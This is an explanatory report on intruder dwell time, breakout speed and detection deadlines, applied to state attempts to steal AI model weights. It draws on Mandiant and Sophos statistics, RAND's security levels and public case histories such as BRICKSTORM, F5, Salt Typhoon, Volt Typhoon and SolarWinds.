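# Attacker dwell time, breakout speed and how fast theft of AI model weights must be detected

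## Stealing model weights and the times that matter

Dwell time is the number of days between the start of an intrusion into a computer network and its detection. Breakout time is how long the intruder takes to get from the first machine to a second one. Security companies publish both measurements, using data from banks, hospitals, retailers, government offices and technology firms, but the figures are also relevant to a newer problem, the theft of AI model weights. The developers of the most capable models each hold a file of weights that a foreign government may want to copy. The file is very large, so copying it takes time. Whether a defender can notice the intruder and cut the connection before the copy is complete depends on how several such times compare.

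### What a thief gets

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are adjusted repeatedly during training, on thousands of processors, until the model performs well. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) put the size of the largest models in the terabytes (trillions of bytes) and expected it to grow.

Training, which sets a model's weights, accounts for nearly all the expense, and using the weights costs very little. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. It compared these with a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one. At that price, GPT-4's estimated training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Besides the weights, a thief needs processors and the model's architecture, which specifies how the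 weights are combined. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights file.

So a state that steals the file skips the costly part. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with stealing research know-how. A stolen training method is useful only to a thief with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run the model, or train it further for other purposes, without doing any research. But know-how carries over to later generations of models, while any single model ages as better ones appear. A government trying to keep level with a rival's industry therefore loses most of the benefit of a stolen model when the next one comes out, though a government that wants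 one particular capability, such as finding flaws in software, still has it.

The developer permanently loses control of a stolen model, because it cannot reset the model as it would a stolen password. When customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can monitor what they do and refuse them access. The NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, notes that developers are less able to monitor use and misuse once people run a model on their own machines. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

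### Which attackers are at issue

RAND sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop it. OC1 covers amateurs, OC2 opportunistic professional hackers, and OC3 crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state hacking institutions, and OC5 the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. The same agency can appear in both OC4 and OC5, depending on how much it spends on one target. OC4, and therefore SL4, matters most for questions of timing. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a leading AI developer has to plan for them, and defences built against criminals will not reliably stop them. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024. The SL4 measures also rely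 a good deal on time. They include hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store, a delay so that someone can review outgoing data, and automatic alerts on the monitoring logs. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation, and they argued over whether limits on output rate work at all.

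### The steps of an intrusion

RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, including bribery, hardware theft and armed break-ins. The published timing figures describe network intrusions, which roughly follow these steps.

An intrusion begins with first access, when the intruder gains control of one machine or account, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw in an edge device (equipment at the border of a network, such as a firewall or a gateway for remote workers). Dwell time and breakout time both start at this point.

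That first machine seldom holds what the intruder came for, so the intruder moves on to other machines and accounts, which is called lateral movement. CrowdStrike, the security company that introduced breakout time, defines it in its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) as the period between initial access and lateral movement onto another system, and gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal groups. Breakout time covers only the first move, and the intruder may need many more to reach the weights.

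The intruder must next learn where the weights are, which accounts can read them and what monitoring they must get past. No standard industry measure covers this stage, but tests by red teams, hired attackers who probe a client's defences, provide a rough substitute. *M-Trends 2024*, the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, states that the firm's own red teams needed five to seven days on average to achieve their objectives (Kutscher, 2024). Those objectives differ from client to client, and a hired tester has less to lose from being noticed than a spy, so the figure mainly shows that a skilled team can cross an ordinary corporate network in about a week.

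An attacker who finds the weights may still be unable to read them. A careful developer encrypts the file, gives few people access, and lets even those people work only through software that does not expose the weights themselves. Getting past these barriers may take longer than all the earlier steps of the attack, or no time at all if somebody has left a less protected copy elsewhere.

Then the intruder sends the data out, a step called exfiltration. Copying time is the time needed to send out a full, usable copy of the weights. A thief who takes a mail archive can use the first message, but a model needs its numbers together, so a tenth of the file does not give the thief a tenth of a working model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists two advantages for the defender: the weights are large, and the traffic of a server running a language model is largely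 predictable, since it should be sending out text. The attacker's advantage is the number of requests that legitimate users make each day, because the server has to keep sending data out to answer them.

Detection can come at any of these steps or long after the last. Kutscher defines dwell time as the period an attacker is on a system "from compromise to detection". Response time runs from the first alert until the intruder's transfer is cut off or, if no transfer has begun, until the intruder no longer has a route for one. It includes the minutes or days an alert sits unread, the work of confirming that it is real, and the decision to disconnect something the business may depend on. CrowdStrike has promoted a "1-10-60 rule" as a target for the best organisations, which should detect an intrusion within a minute, understand it within ten and eject the intruder within an hour. The rule does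 not measure how long responses actually take.

### The condition for stopping a theft

The security writer Winn Schwartau relates these times in the formula P > D + R, meaning that protection must last longer than detection and reaction combined. He gives the example of a jewellery store whose window offers no protection. If the alarm goes off in one second and the police arrive two minutes later, robbers who finish in under 121 seconds get away.

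For model weights, protection ends when a usable copy is outside. Write *a* for the moment of the first alert, *R* for the response time, *s* for the moment the transfer starts and *C* for the copying time. The defender stops the theft if

*a* + *R* < *s* + *C*.

The detection deadline, the latest time at which an alert still helps, is *s* + *C* − *R*. If the first alert comes from the transfer itself, the time before *s* has already passed. Copying time is then the only protection in Schwartau's inequality, so the delay in noticing the transfer plus the response time must be shorter than *C*.

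Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, looked for real values of the three quantities in a public database of breaches. Among 1,795 entries involving hacking or malicious software, only five gave an exact figure for how long it took before data left. Four of those also gave a comparable discovery time, and in all four the breach was discovered after data had left. In one, data left after 2 days and discovery took 15 days; in another, the times were two months and a year. They call the result very preliminary. Another reason for caution is that the database records an exfiltration time only for incidents in which data got out, so it omits intruders who were expelled before then. The recorded time is also when the first data left, whereas someone stealing model weights needs to get nearly all of them out.

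People who guard physical valuables have used the same inequality for much longer. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on protecting nuclear sites adds that obstacles help the response only if the intruder meets them after the first detection. A thick wall gives the guards no extra time to respond if an intruder drills through it all night unobserved. *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a set of training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, shows this in a table. In one example, the thieves need 130 seconds to complete the theft and the guards need 50 to respond. An alarm at the end of the first step leaves 100 seconds, but an alarm while the thieves are gathering what they came for leaves only 35, which is too few. In another example, the guards need 140 seconds and an alarm at the building's door leaves only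 100. Adding obstacles and cameras to confirm the alarm raises the remaining time to 160 seconds, so the guards arrive in time even though they are no faster. A cap on the rate at which data may leave a network can similarly give defenders more time to respond after they detect the theft of a weight file.

An invented example illustrates the calculation for model weights. An intruder enters an AI developer's network on day 0 and reaches a second machine six hours later. The intruder finds where the weights are stored on day 20, obtains the means to read them on day 26, and begins sending them out at the start of day 28. The developer's response time is 12 hours.

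| When the first alert comes | Time left if copying takes 48 hours | Time left if copying takes 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, move to a second machine | 29 days 18 hours | 28 days |
| Day 20, weights located | 10 days | 8 days 6 hours |
| Day 26, weights readable | 4 days | 2 days 6 hours |
| Day 28, transfer begins | 48 hours | 6 hours |
| Day 29, 40 hours after the transfer began | 8 hours | none, the copy is complete |

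If copying the weights takes 48 hours, the developer can stop the theft in every row except the last. With a 6-hour copy, an alert at the first byte is too late, because the response takes twice as long as the transfer. The developer would have to detect the attacker by the evening of day 27, before the transfer starts. The three earlier alerts leave days to spare in both columns.

Early alerts give more time but less reason to act, so a defender should not rely on them alone. A strange login on an employee's laptop looks like many others, and nothing about it points to the weights, whereas a terabyte leaving a weight store is hard to explain innocently. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) nonetheless advises security teams to treat minor alerts as critical, since stopping an attack while it is still on a single system works far better than recovering later. The advice concerns criminals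 who pass access from one group to another within seconds, but the reasoning also applies to spies. Responding to an early alert can also take longer. An intruder who has been inside for 20 days may have several ways back in. If finding them all takes 12 days instead of 12 hours, the alert on day 20 also fails to prevent the theft, unless somebody closes off the weight store in the meantime.

### Two readings of a long dwell time

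Dwell time alone does not show whether a theft succeeded. In the invented case with the 48-hour copy, the weights stay inside if an alert comes on day 26, for a dwell time of 26 days. If the alert comes late on day 29, the weights are already gone, even though the dwell time is only about three days longer.

Each day an intruder goes unnoticed is a failure of monitoring, but until the copy is complete it is also a day on which an alert could come in time. A victim therefore has many more chances to catch a state group that needs a month to reach the weights than one that needs an afternoon. Only the days before the detection deadline count as chances. If nobody notices the hypothetical intruder until day 122, the median that Mandiant reports for espionage cases, an alert could have come in time during roughly the first 29 days, but for the last 92 the copy was already abroad.

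Some of the days when detection would still be useful offer more chances to detect an intruder than others. Monitoring detects an intruder's actions, such as logging in, scanning the network or opening a file, so an intruder who does nothing for three weeks is hard to detect during that time. Oak Ridge's method accordingly counts the steps of a theft as the opportunities for detection, and uses timing only to work out whether the guards would still arrive in time. Long espionage dwell times may include a lot of this inactivity. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes criminal groups as working for immediate impact and espionage groups as working for extreme persistence. Persistence is useful to a spy who reads diplomatic mail, because more mail will arrive tomorrow. A thief who wants one file can leave once it is copied, and might cross the network much faster than the espionage figures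 suggest.

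## How long intruders stay undetected: Mandiant's dwell time figures

The median of 122 days for espionage comes from *M-Trends*, which Kutscher notes has appeared for 17 years. People usually quote the report's global median dwell time across all kinds of intrusion, which was 14 days for 2025. The espionage figure is almost nine times as long. An AI developer worried about a foreign intelligence service needs the espionage figure and needs to know how reliable it is.

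### How Mandiant computes dwell time

Both figures come from Mandiant's own investigations. When a company hires the firm after an intrusion, investigators look for the earliest trace of the intruder, such as a strange login or a malicious file, and count the days from that trace until someone first noticed the intrusion. That may be the victim's staff or an outsider, such as the police or another security company. In other cases, the intruder reveals the attack by demanding a ransom.

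The 2026 edition is based on more than 500,000 hours that Mandiant staff spent in 2025 investigating targeted attacks. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives 450,000 hours for the year before. We can't tell from the hours how many espionage intrusions the 122-day median is based on, and if it was only a few dozen, the median could change a good deal by chance from one year to the next. Mandiant also counts intrusions by the year of the investigation, so one that began in 2023 and came to light in 2025 counts towards 2025.

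Dwell times vary widely, so it makes sense to report the median (the middle case when all cases are ordered by length) instead of the average. Take seven invented intrusions that lasted 2, 4, 9, 14, 30, 122 and 1,000 days. The median is 14 days and the average is 169. If the longest had lasted 2,000 days, the average would rise to 312 and the median would still be 14. A single forgotten backdoor therefore can't distort the yearly figure. However, the median doesn't show how long the worst cases lasted, and a spy's intrusion into an AI developer is likely to be one of them.

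Sources also describe dwell time differently, which matters for theft. Kutscher counts every day up to detection, while ITWeb's *Global median dwell time declines to just over two weeks* (2023) describes the same statistic as the number of days an attacker is present before detection. The two agree if the intruder is still there at detection. But Barracuda's *Dwell time declining* (2024) lists three ways an intruder's stay can end: the victim finds and evicts the intruder, the intruder sets off something noisy such as ransomware, or the intruder gets what it came for and withdraws. If a thief leaves on day 10 and the victim finds the traces on day 100, the dwell time is 100 days by Kutscher's description and 10 by ITWeb's. Such cases do reach investigators, since ITWeb mentions outsiders alerting organisations to compromises that were already over.

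### From more than a year to 14 days

Mandiant's early reports put the median dwell time for 2011 at more than a year. SecurityWeek's coverage of the 2026 edition gives 146 days for 2015. The median had fallen to 24 days by 2020 and has varied much less since.

| Period of the investigations | Global median dwell time |
|---|---|
| 2011 | more than a year |
| 2015 | 146 days |
| 2020 | 24 days |
| October 2020 to December 2021 | 21 days |
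| 2022 | 16 days |
| 2023 | 10 days |
| 2024 | 11 days |
| 2025 | 14 days |

The reporting periods vary in length. *Dwell time dips down, but hasty hackers still have the upper hand* (Hurley, 2022) reports that the 21-day figure covers fifteen months. Dwell time also did not fall steadily. Bisson (2018) reported increases in several regions in 2017.

Better monitoring and ransomware each explain some of the decline. Kutscher named ransomware as a factor when the median dropped from 16 days to 10. A ransomware group has to tell its victim about the attack to get paid. If it encrypts a company's files five days after breaking in, the dwell time is recorded as five days, even if the company had no monitoring and would not have noticed a quiet intruder for a year. According to Kutscher, the median in 2024 was 5 days when the attacker gave notice, 10 when the victim found the intrusion and 26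 when an outsider reported it.

Mandiant found that attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 14% of all its 2025 investigations and in 44% of the ransomware cases. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) reports that ransomware made up 13% of the investigations, so ransomware cases in which the attacker told the victim were about 6% of all investigations. Most of the other announcements presumably came from criminals who steal data and demand money to keep it private. A government that has copied a model's weights has no reason to announce it, so none of this improvement carries over to the theft of weights.

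A global median can be a poor guide to dwell time for any particular group of victims. HITB's *Mandiant*, a news item on the 2022 edition, reports that median dwell time fell in one year from 76 days to 21 in the Asia-Pacific region and from 66 to 48 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, while it stayed at 17 in the Americas. The global median fell by three days that year.

The rise in median dwell time from 11 days to 14 in 2025 may have come largely from a change in the kinds of intruder. Mandiant attributes the rise to espionage and to North Koreans working under false identities. Espionage groups made up 16% of the threat clusters it observed, up from 8% the year before, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. A threat cluster is activity that analysts attribute to one actor, so these are not shares of cases, but they allow a rough calculation. Suppose 8 of every 100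 investigations concern espionage and all 8 last longer than the overall median. If the other 92 cases are ranked from shortest to longest, the overall median is at about the 50th, or 54% of the way up the list. With 16 espionage cases, it is at about the 50th of 84, or 60% of the way up. Because dwell times range from hours to years, that shift could easily add three days, even if companies found criminals as quickly as before.

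The split by who discovered the intruder fits this account less well. The median fell from 10 days in 2024 to 9 in 2025 when victims found the intruder themselves, and from 26 days to 25 when outsiders told them (2025 values from CSO Online). Victims also made a larger share of the discoveries. Each of these changes should have lowered the global median, but it rose.

That is arithmetically possible because a group's median is the length of its middle case, so cases a little above the middle can grow longer without changing it. The cases in which the attacker gave notice may have lengthened as well. Mandiant saw slightly fewer intrusions detected within a week and more that lasted between a week and six months. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the firm links this shift to groups that rely on tools already available to them.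 These groups bring in little software of their own that a scanner could recognise.

### Espionage and false employees: 122 days

Half of the espionage intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 had gone undetected for more than about four months. Kutscher writes that the median "for both categories", espionage and North Korean IT workers, was 122 days. This most naturally means that each category had a median of 122 days, though it would be something of a coincidence for two such different kinds of case to match to the day. The wording could also mean a single median for the two combined, in which case the median for espionage alone could be higher or lower than 122 days.

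Pooling the two kinds of case would give a result that describes neither very well, because they begin so differently. North Korea places its citizens as remote IT contractors with foreign companies, under false identities, to earn money for the state. The company issues the worker's account and laptop, so the logins are authorised and look like any other contractor's. Detection depends on somebody discovering the false identity. A spy who breaks in through a flaw in a firewall leaves different evidence, at least in principle, and a defender would look for it with different tools.

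An AI developer would learn more from the share of espionage cases detected within the first week or month than from the median, because in those cases an alert had a fair chance of coming before the data left. A median of 122 days is consistent with a third of the intruders being found within a month, or with almost none. The overall figures don't show which is true for espionage, because most of the short cases are criminal intrusions.

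### Intrusions missing from the sample

Mandiant's data include only intrusions that somebody has detected. Statisticians call this censoring if they know that the missing cases exist, and truncation if they don't. The problem is serious for dwell time because the length of an intrusion affects the chance that it is missing from the data.

Consider a hypothetical set of eleven espionage intrusions. Victims have detected seven of them, after 20, 45, 80, 122, 200, 390 and 700 days, so the reported median is 122 days. The other four intruders are still undetected after 400, 500, 600 and 900 days. Nobody knows how long these four intrusions will last, but each has already lasted more than 390 days. The median of all eleven is the sixth shortest, which is therefore 390 days, more than three times the reported figure.

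The size of the error depends on *u*, the share of intrusions that nobody detects. Suppose the undetected intrusions all outlast the true median. If the detected cases are ranked from shortest to longest, the true median then lies at the fraction 0.5 / (1 − *u*) of the way up the list. If a fifth of intrusions go undetected, it lies 63% of the way up. At two fifths it lies 83% of the way up, among cases that look exceptional in the published data. Once *u* passes one half, the true median is longer than any detected case. Nobody can measure *u* for state espionage from incident records, so the formula can't correct the reported median, but it shows how quickly a moderate number of missed cases makes that median unreliable.

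Growth in the number of intrusions has a similar effect, even when victims eventually detect every one. Suppose half of all intrusions last one month, half last two years, and the number of new intrusions doubles every year. The short intrusions detected today began a month ago, while the long ones began two years ago, when about a quarter as many intrusions were starting. Investigators would see nearly four short cases for each long one and report a median of one month, even though half of intrusions last two years.

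Better detection can raise the dwell time recorded that year. When a security company works out how to recognise a particular backdoor, customers who search their old equipment for it may find intrusions that began long before. This may have contributed to the 2025 figures, in which cases involving a backdoor called BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days. It is a reason to be careful about treating a rise in any single year as bad news or a fall as good news.

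Investigators also can't always tell when an intrusion began. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, and Kutscher warns that this leaves them unable to see how a longer intrusion started. If a spy entered 300 days before detection but the oldest surviving trace is 90 days old, an investigator might record 90 days or leave the case out for lack of a start date. Either choice lowers the median. Mandiant adds that skilled intruders clear logs and disguise when they changed files, and that edge devices store little evidence.

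The median dwell time for espionage cases is longer than 90 days, so in at least half of them investigators dated the intrusion using evidence older than a standard 90-day log. Where they found no older evidence, the recorded dwell time is probably too short.

Missing records are common in criminal cases as well. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos, lists missing logs among the most frequent problems its incident investigators met. Some firewalls kept records for seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours. Sophos also says it set aside incidents that its staff could not clarify well enough. That is sensible for a report on attackers' methods, but it may remove from the dwell time figures the intrusions with the poorest evidence, which are likely to include some of the longest.

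### Whose intrusions the figures describe

Mandiant's sample consists of organisations that hired Mandiant. It misses many short intrusions, because a company whose own staff remove an intruder within an hour seldom needs to pay for an outside investigation. It also misses many long ones, because a company with no monitoring may never learn that it needs an investigator. The first gap raises the median dwell time and the second lowers it, and there is no good way to tell from the published numbers which effect is larger.

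Sophos's figures show how much median dwell time depends on the clientele. Its median was three days across 661 cases that its teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025, compared with Mandiant's 14 days for nearly the same period. Sophos's median could be lower even if it is no better at detection, because some 84% of its cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees and about 69% from customers who already paid it to monitor their systems around the clock. The median was two days for these monitored customers and five days for clients who called in the incident response team, or six days if ransomware cases are excluded.

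Monitoring must account for part of the gap between two days and five. Selection accounts for another part, since the people who call an emergency service are mostly those whose earlier defences have failed. A median can also fall because the sample changes. SecurityBrief UK reported the previous year that Sophos's median had dropped from four days to two because the company had added the monitored customers to its data, so the drop does not show that defenders halved their detection time.

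Sophos breaks down its dwell times by service and by whether the attack involved ransomware, but gives no figure for state espionage, so its figures can't be used to check the 122 days directly. Across all types of attack, it reports that exfiltration came about 79 hours after the start and 1.87 hours before detection. So even in a sample with a median dwell time of three days, the alert typically came after data had begun to leave. Ransomware contributes to this pattern because those groups often steal files shortly before encrypting everything, which reveals the attack. An alert two hours into the transfer would be too late to stop the theft of a folder of contracts, but could still be early enough if the thief has terabytes to move.

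### Which way the espionage figure errs

The figure of 122 days is probably too low for an intruder who means to stay. Undetected cases, expired logs and growth in the number of intrusions all shorten the recorded median, and spies try harder than criminals to avoid detection and outlast the logs. Spies also leave no ransom note, which in many criminal cases reveals the intrusion and guarantees an end date. Fewer factors lengthen the median. Companies that catch a spy in the first hours may never call Mandiant, so those short cases go uncounted, and a successful search for one backdoor can add many old cases to a single year. These effects could be large in a particular year, but they are unlikely to outweigh the intrusions nobody has found.

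We can only guess how far the reported median falls below the true one, because the published data don't show what share of state intrusions victims eventually detect. If they detect nine in ten, the true median is not far above the reported one. If they detect half, the true median is at least as long as the longest intrusions on record.

Model weight theft complicates dwell time figures because the thief may not mean to stay. If a group reached the weights in ten days, copied them and left, defenders would have ten days of activity to detect. After that, they could discover the theft only by finding old traces. If nobody looks before the 90-day logs expire, the intrusion may never be counted, and uncounted thefts would not affect the published median.

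## State intrusions that stayed hidden for months or years

Victims, investigators and governments have described several long intrusions in some detail. These case histories show some of what espionage groups did in the months before anyone noticed them, which a median dwell time can't show. The cases below are public because somebody eventually found the intruder and chose to write about it. Like Mandiant's sample, they leave out undetected intrusions and most of those that a victim's own staff ended quickly. They therefore show what state intruders can do without being noticed, but give little evidence of how often it happens.

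### The BRICKSTORM intrusions

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return to a machine at will. Its cases had an average dwell time of 393 days. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Mandiant investigated from March 2025 onwards at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms, and attributes them to a suspected Chinese group and others closely related to it.

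Mandiant often could not establish how the intruders got in, because the evidence had expired. The 393-day average may therefore be too low, though a few very long cases could also have raised it. The surviving evidence pointed to edge devices and remote-access equipment. In at least one case the group used a zero-day, a flaw the manufacturer had not yet fixed. The group then put BRICKSTORM on appliances, devices such as firewalls that come with their software already installed. Many appliances can't run EDR, the monitoring software companies put on ordinary computers. Companies also tend to leave appliances out of their inventories and central logs.

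The intruders read the mail of selected people, including developers and system administrators, and took source code. In several cases they logged in to the company's internal code store with a legitimate account and downloaded whole repositories as compressed archives. In a log, this looks much like a developer fetching code. Yoder and colleagues think the stolen material could help the group find new flaws in widely used products and reach the victims' customers.

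In several cases, the intruders had removed BRICKSTORM from the compromised systems before the intrusion was discovered, and investigators found it only in old backups. A company can learn from such a discovery that it was spied on, but too late to stop a theft.

CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and Canada's cyber centre, gives a timeline for one victim. On 11 April 2024, the intruders used a web server at the border of the victim's network, though it is not known how or when they first gained control of it. The same day, they moved to a server that checks passwords for that border zone and copied its database of accounts. On 12 April, they reached the equivalent server in the internal network. They copied that database too, and used an outside IT provider's account from it to reach the server that manages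 the victim's virtual machines. They kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, about 510 days after the first recorded activity.

The intruders took about a day to get from the border into the internal network, then stayed for well over a year. An equally skilled group that wanted only a single file might have taken it in April 2024.

Removal can fail as well. At one victim, the group installed a fresh copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had begun, with a timer that kept it silent until a date months ahead. The Hacker News (2026) reports a similar case in which the security company Volexity found a BRICKSTORM intruder in September 2025, at least 18 months after the first compromise. The victim cleaned its systems, but the intruder came back with stolen administrator credentials. Volexity then discovered that the group had also compromised the company that managed the victim's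 IT, and probably entered through it. The victim could not have closed that route by searching its own network.

### The theft of F5's source code

F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that direct and protect network traffic for many large organisations. F5 disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the US securities regulator, that it had learned on 9 August 2025 of a state intruder with "long-term, persistent access" to some of its systems, including the BIG-IP development environment. The intruder had taken files containing parts of the source code, information about flaws that F5 was still fixing, and configuration details for a small percentage of customers.

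F5's filing gave the date it discovered the intruder, but not how it did so or when the intruder got in. Claims Journal (2025), reprinting a Bloomberg story based on unnamed people whom F5 had briefed, puts the entry in late 2023, so the intruder went undetected for at least 19 months. According to these people, the group got in through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet against the advice F5 gives its customers. The group then moved to the company's virtual machines and did almost nothing for more than a year. One of the people said the pause was meant to outlast the victim's logs, which many companies delete after about a year because storing them is expensive.

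Removal seems to have gone better than in the Volexity case. In its filing of 15 October, 67 days after the discovery, F5 said it believed it had contained the intruder and that it had seen no new unauthorised activity since starting that work.

F5's case is the closest of these to the theft of model weights, because a state group broke into a technology company, reached the systems where it builds its main product and stole part of that product. People familiar with the attack told Bloomberg that the intruders used BRICKSTORM, so F5 may be another victim of the same campaign, and its case is not fully independent evidence.

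### Salt Typhoon in telephone networks

Salt Typhoon is a Chinese state group that collects communications from telephone and internet companies. In the NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), agencies from 13 countries trace its operations to at least 2021. ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations* reports victims in more than 80 countries.

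Accounts differ on how the group got in. The agencies say it had considerable success exploiting publicly known flaws in routers and other edge devices, and that they had not seen it use secret flaws (zero-days). Cisco Talos, the research arm of Cisco, which made many of the routers, found likely use of a known flaw in only one of its cases. In all the others, the group had logged in with stolen credentials. The difference may reflect which incidents each investigated. In either account, the group got into some of the largest networks in the world without needing a secret flaw. It stayed in one of those networks for more than three years.

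Anne Neuberger, then a White House security official, told reporters that the group had taken over a single administrator account with access to more than 100,000 routers at one telephone company, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The group could locate millions of people at will, but it probably stole the communications of fewer than 100. Neuberger said officials would likely never know some details of the campaign's scale.

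Removing the group took far longer than it did at F5. American officials began investigating in late spring 2024, and the group was still inside the networks in December, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, counts nine major American providers among the victims, and in July 2025 it still saw no indication that the companies had fully dealt with the intrusion (CNAS, 2025).

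The agencies suggest that victims, where possible, map the intruder's whole access before removing all of it at once, which explains some of the delay. The group keeps several ways into each network and often compromises mail servers or administrators' accounts to watch for signs that someone has noticed it. If the victim closes one route, the intruder may learn of the investigation and entrench itself elsewhere.

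This advice is risky for an AI developer, because the intruder may copy the weights while staff are still mapping the intrusion. The developer would do better to disconnect the weight store immediately, although this warns the intruder. Disconnecting it could take minutes, even if expelling the group takes a year.

The agencies also describe one intrusion that was stopped before the group could go further into the network. The group had used a router's built-in recording function, probably to collect administrators' login traffic, and had begun to export the recordings. One case is not enough to estimate how often intrusions are caught this early, but it shows that a defender can catch this group while it is still gathering passwords.

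### Volt Typhoon and preparation for sabotage

Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group, had the longest stay in these cases. American agencies warned in February 2024 that it had entered water, transport, energy and communications companies through flaws in routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways. The group relied heavily on stolen administrator credentials and had kept its access to some victims for at least five years, according to Axios' *China had "persistent" access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (2024).

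According to Digital Watch's *Intelligence advisory*, the agencies inferred from the intruder's targets and behaviour that its main purpose was to have a route from office networks to the machines that run physical equipment, ready for use in a crisis, rather than to steal data. An intruder with this aim benefits from staying in place. It has little reason to send much data out, and can go for long periods without doing anything that monitoring might detect.

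Five years is therefore a poor estimate of how long the theft of a weight file could go unnoticed, because the thief has to move terabytes out of the network, and monitoring could detect that traffic. But Volt Typhoon shows that a state can keep undetected access to a network for longer than most AI models stay competitive. A group could wait in this way at an AI developer and begin the theft when a model worth stealing appears, so the active part of a very long intrusion might last only days.

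### SolarWinds

In 2019 Russian intelligence officers broke into SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software manages other companies' networks. They hid a backdoor in Orion updates that SolarWinds began distributing in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The US government later found that the intruders had gone further into the networks of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

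A customer, the security company FireEye, raised the alarm in December 2020. Its staff noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to confirm an employee's logins without the employee's knowledge. By then the intruders had stolen the tools FireEye used to test its clients' defences and had read mail at several government departments.

Someone phoned the employee to ask about that very minor alert, and the call exposed an operation that had run for about nine months inside organisations with far larger security budgets than most. The case supports Mandiant's advice to take small alerts seriously, though the attackers had already stolen FireEye's own tools by then.

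Agencies disconnected Orion quickly, but the intruders had created other ways into some victims' systems, including forged logins, and CISA warned that removing the intruders would be complex. SolarWinds first dated the intrusion to September 2019 but later found signs of activity from January 2019.

### Why monitoring missed the intruders

Most of these groups worked from equipment that nobody was monitoring. A company might have EDR on every laptop but none on the firewall they all connect through.

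The same gap can expose even a monitored server. In at least two BRICKSTORM cases, the intruders used the management server to clone virtual machines that held passwords. They never switched the clones on, so the security software inside them never ran. In one logged case, the intruder copied a password server and deleted the copy within 28 minutes. An AI developer that closely monitors the server holding its model weights, but not the equipment that hosts it, could have the weights stolen in a similar way.

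The intruders were harder to distinguish from staff because they used valid accounts. Security software can recognise a malicious program, but an administrator's account logging in to a router is normally routine. The intruders also used functions already built into the victims' systems, a practice known as "living off the land". Salt Typhoon, for instance, recorded traffic with the routers' own diagnostic tools, which left less for a scanner to detect.

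Such intruders can still be detected. Yoder and colleagues point out that an appliance's management address should contact the internet only for updates and for reports to the manufacturer, so any other connection deserves investigation. A company can check for such connections without installing anything on the appliance. The cloning also left entries in the management server's log that would have given anyone who read them reason for suspicion.

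Some manufacturers are also adding EDR to their edge devices. In F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), security chief Christopher Burger called the company's controls "uneven" and reported that F5 now runs EDR on its own BIG-IP devices at the edge of its network. F5 began offering the same software to customers, first for the virtual version of BIG-IP and later for the hardware. F5 added this protection only after a state group had taken its source code, which suggests that edge devices commonly lacked it in 2025, even at companies that sell security equipment.

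### What expired logs hide

If a company keeps its logs for *N* days and discovers an intrusion *L* days after it began, the logs cover at most *N*/*L* of the intrusion. The table lists this upper limit for the cases with usable dates, and dates the entry into F5 to 1 December 2023.

| Intrusion | Length in days | Share covered by 90-day logs | Share covered by one-year logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRICKSTORM, average | 393 | 23% | 93% |
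| BRICKSTORM, CISA's victim | 510 | 18% | 72% |
| F5 | about 620 | 15% | 59% |
| Salt Typhoon, one network | more than 1,095 | under 8% | under 33% |
| Volt Typhoon, some victims | at least 1,826 | 5% or less | 20% or less |

The missing part is always the beginning, when the intruder enters, collects passwords and learns its way around. A victim that can't tell how the intruder got in doesn't know which flaw to fix, and the intruder may use that flaw again.

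Expired logs can also hide the theft itself. Suppose a thief enters on day 0, sends out a code archive on day 40 and stays until the victim finds the backdoor on day 393. If the victim keeps logs for 90 days, the oldest remaining entries are from day 303. They show the backdoor's traffic to the thief, but the record of the large transfer was deleted on day 130. Investigators can list what the stolen accounts could access, but can't determine what the thief took.

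How much a company can conclude from finding "no evidence" of theft depends on how much of the intrusion its records cover. If it has complete records of outgoing traffic, probably nothing left, but if the records cover only a seventh of the intrusion, the finding means very little. F5 reported no evidence that the intruder had accessed its financial or customer-management systems, but readers can't judge that without knowing how far back its logs went.

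F5's statement that nobody had altered its source code is better supported, because two outside firms reviewed the matter and reviewers can examine the code itself for changes. Such a check cannot reveal theft, because copying a file does not change it. An AI developer could likewise confirm that its weights were intact and still not know whether a foreign government had a copy.

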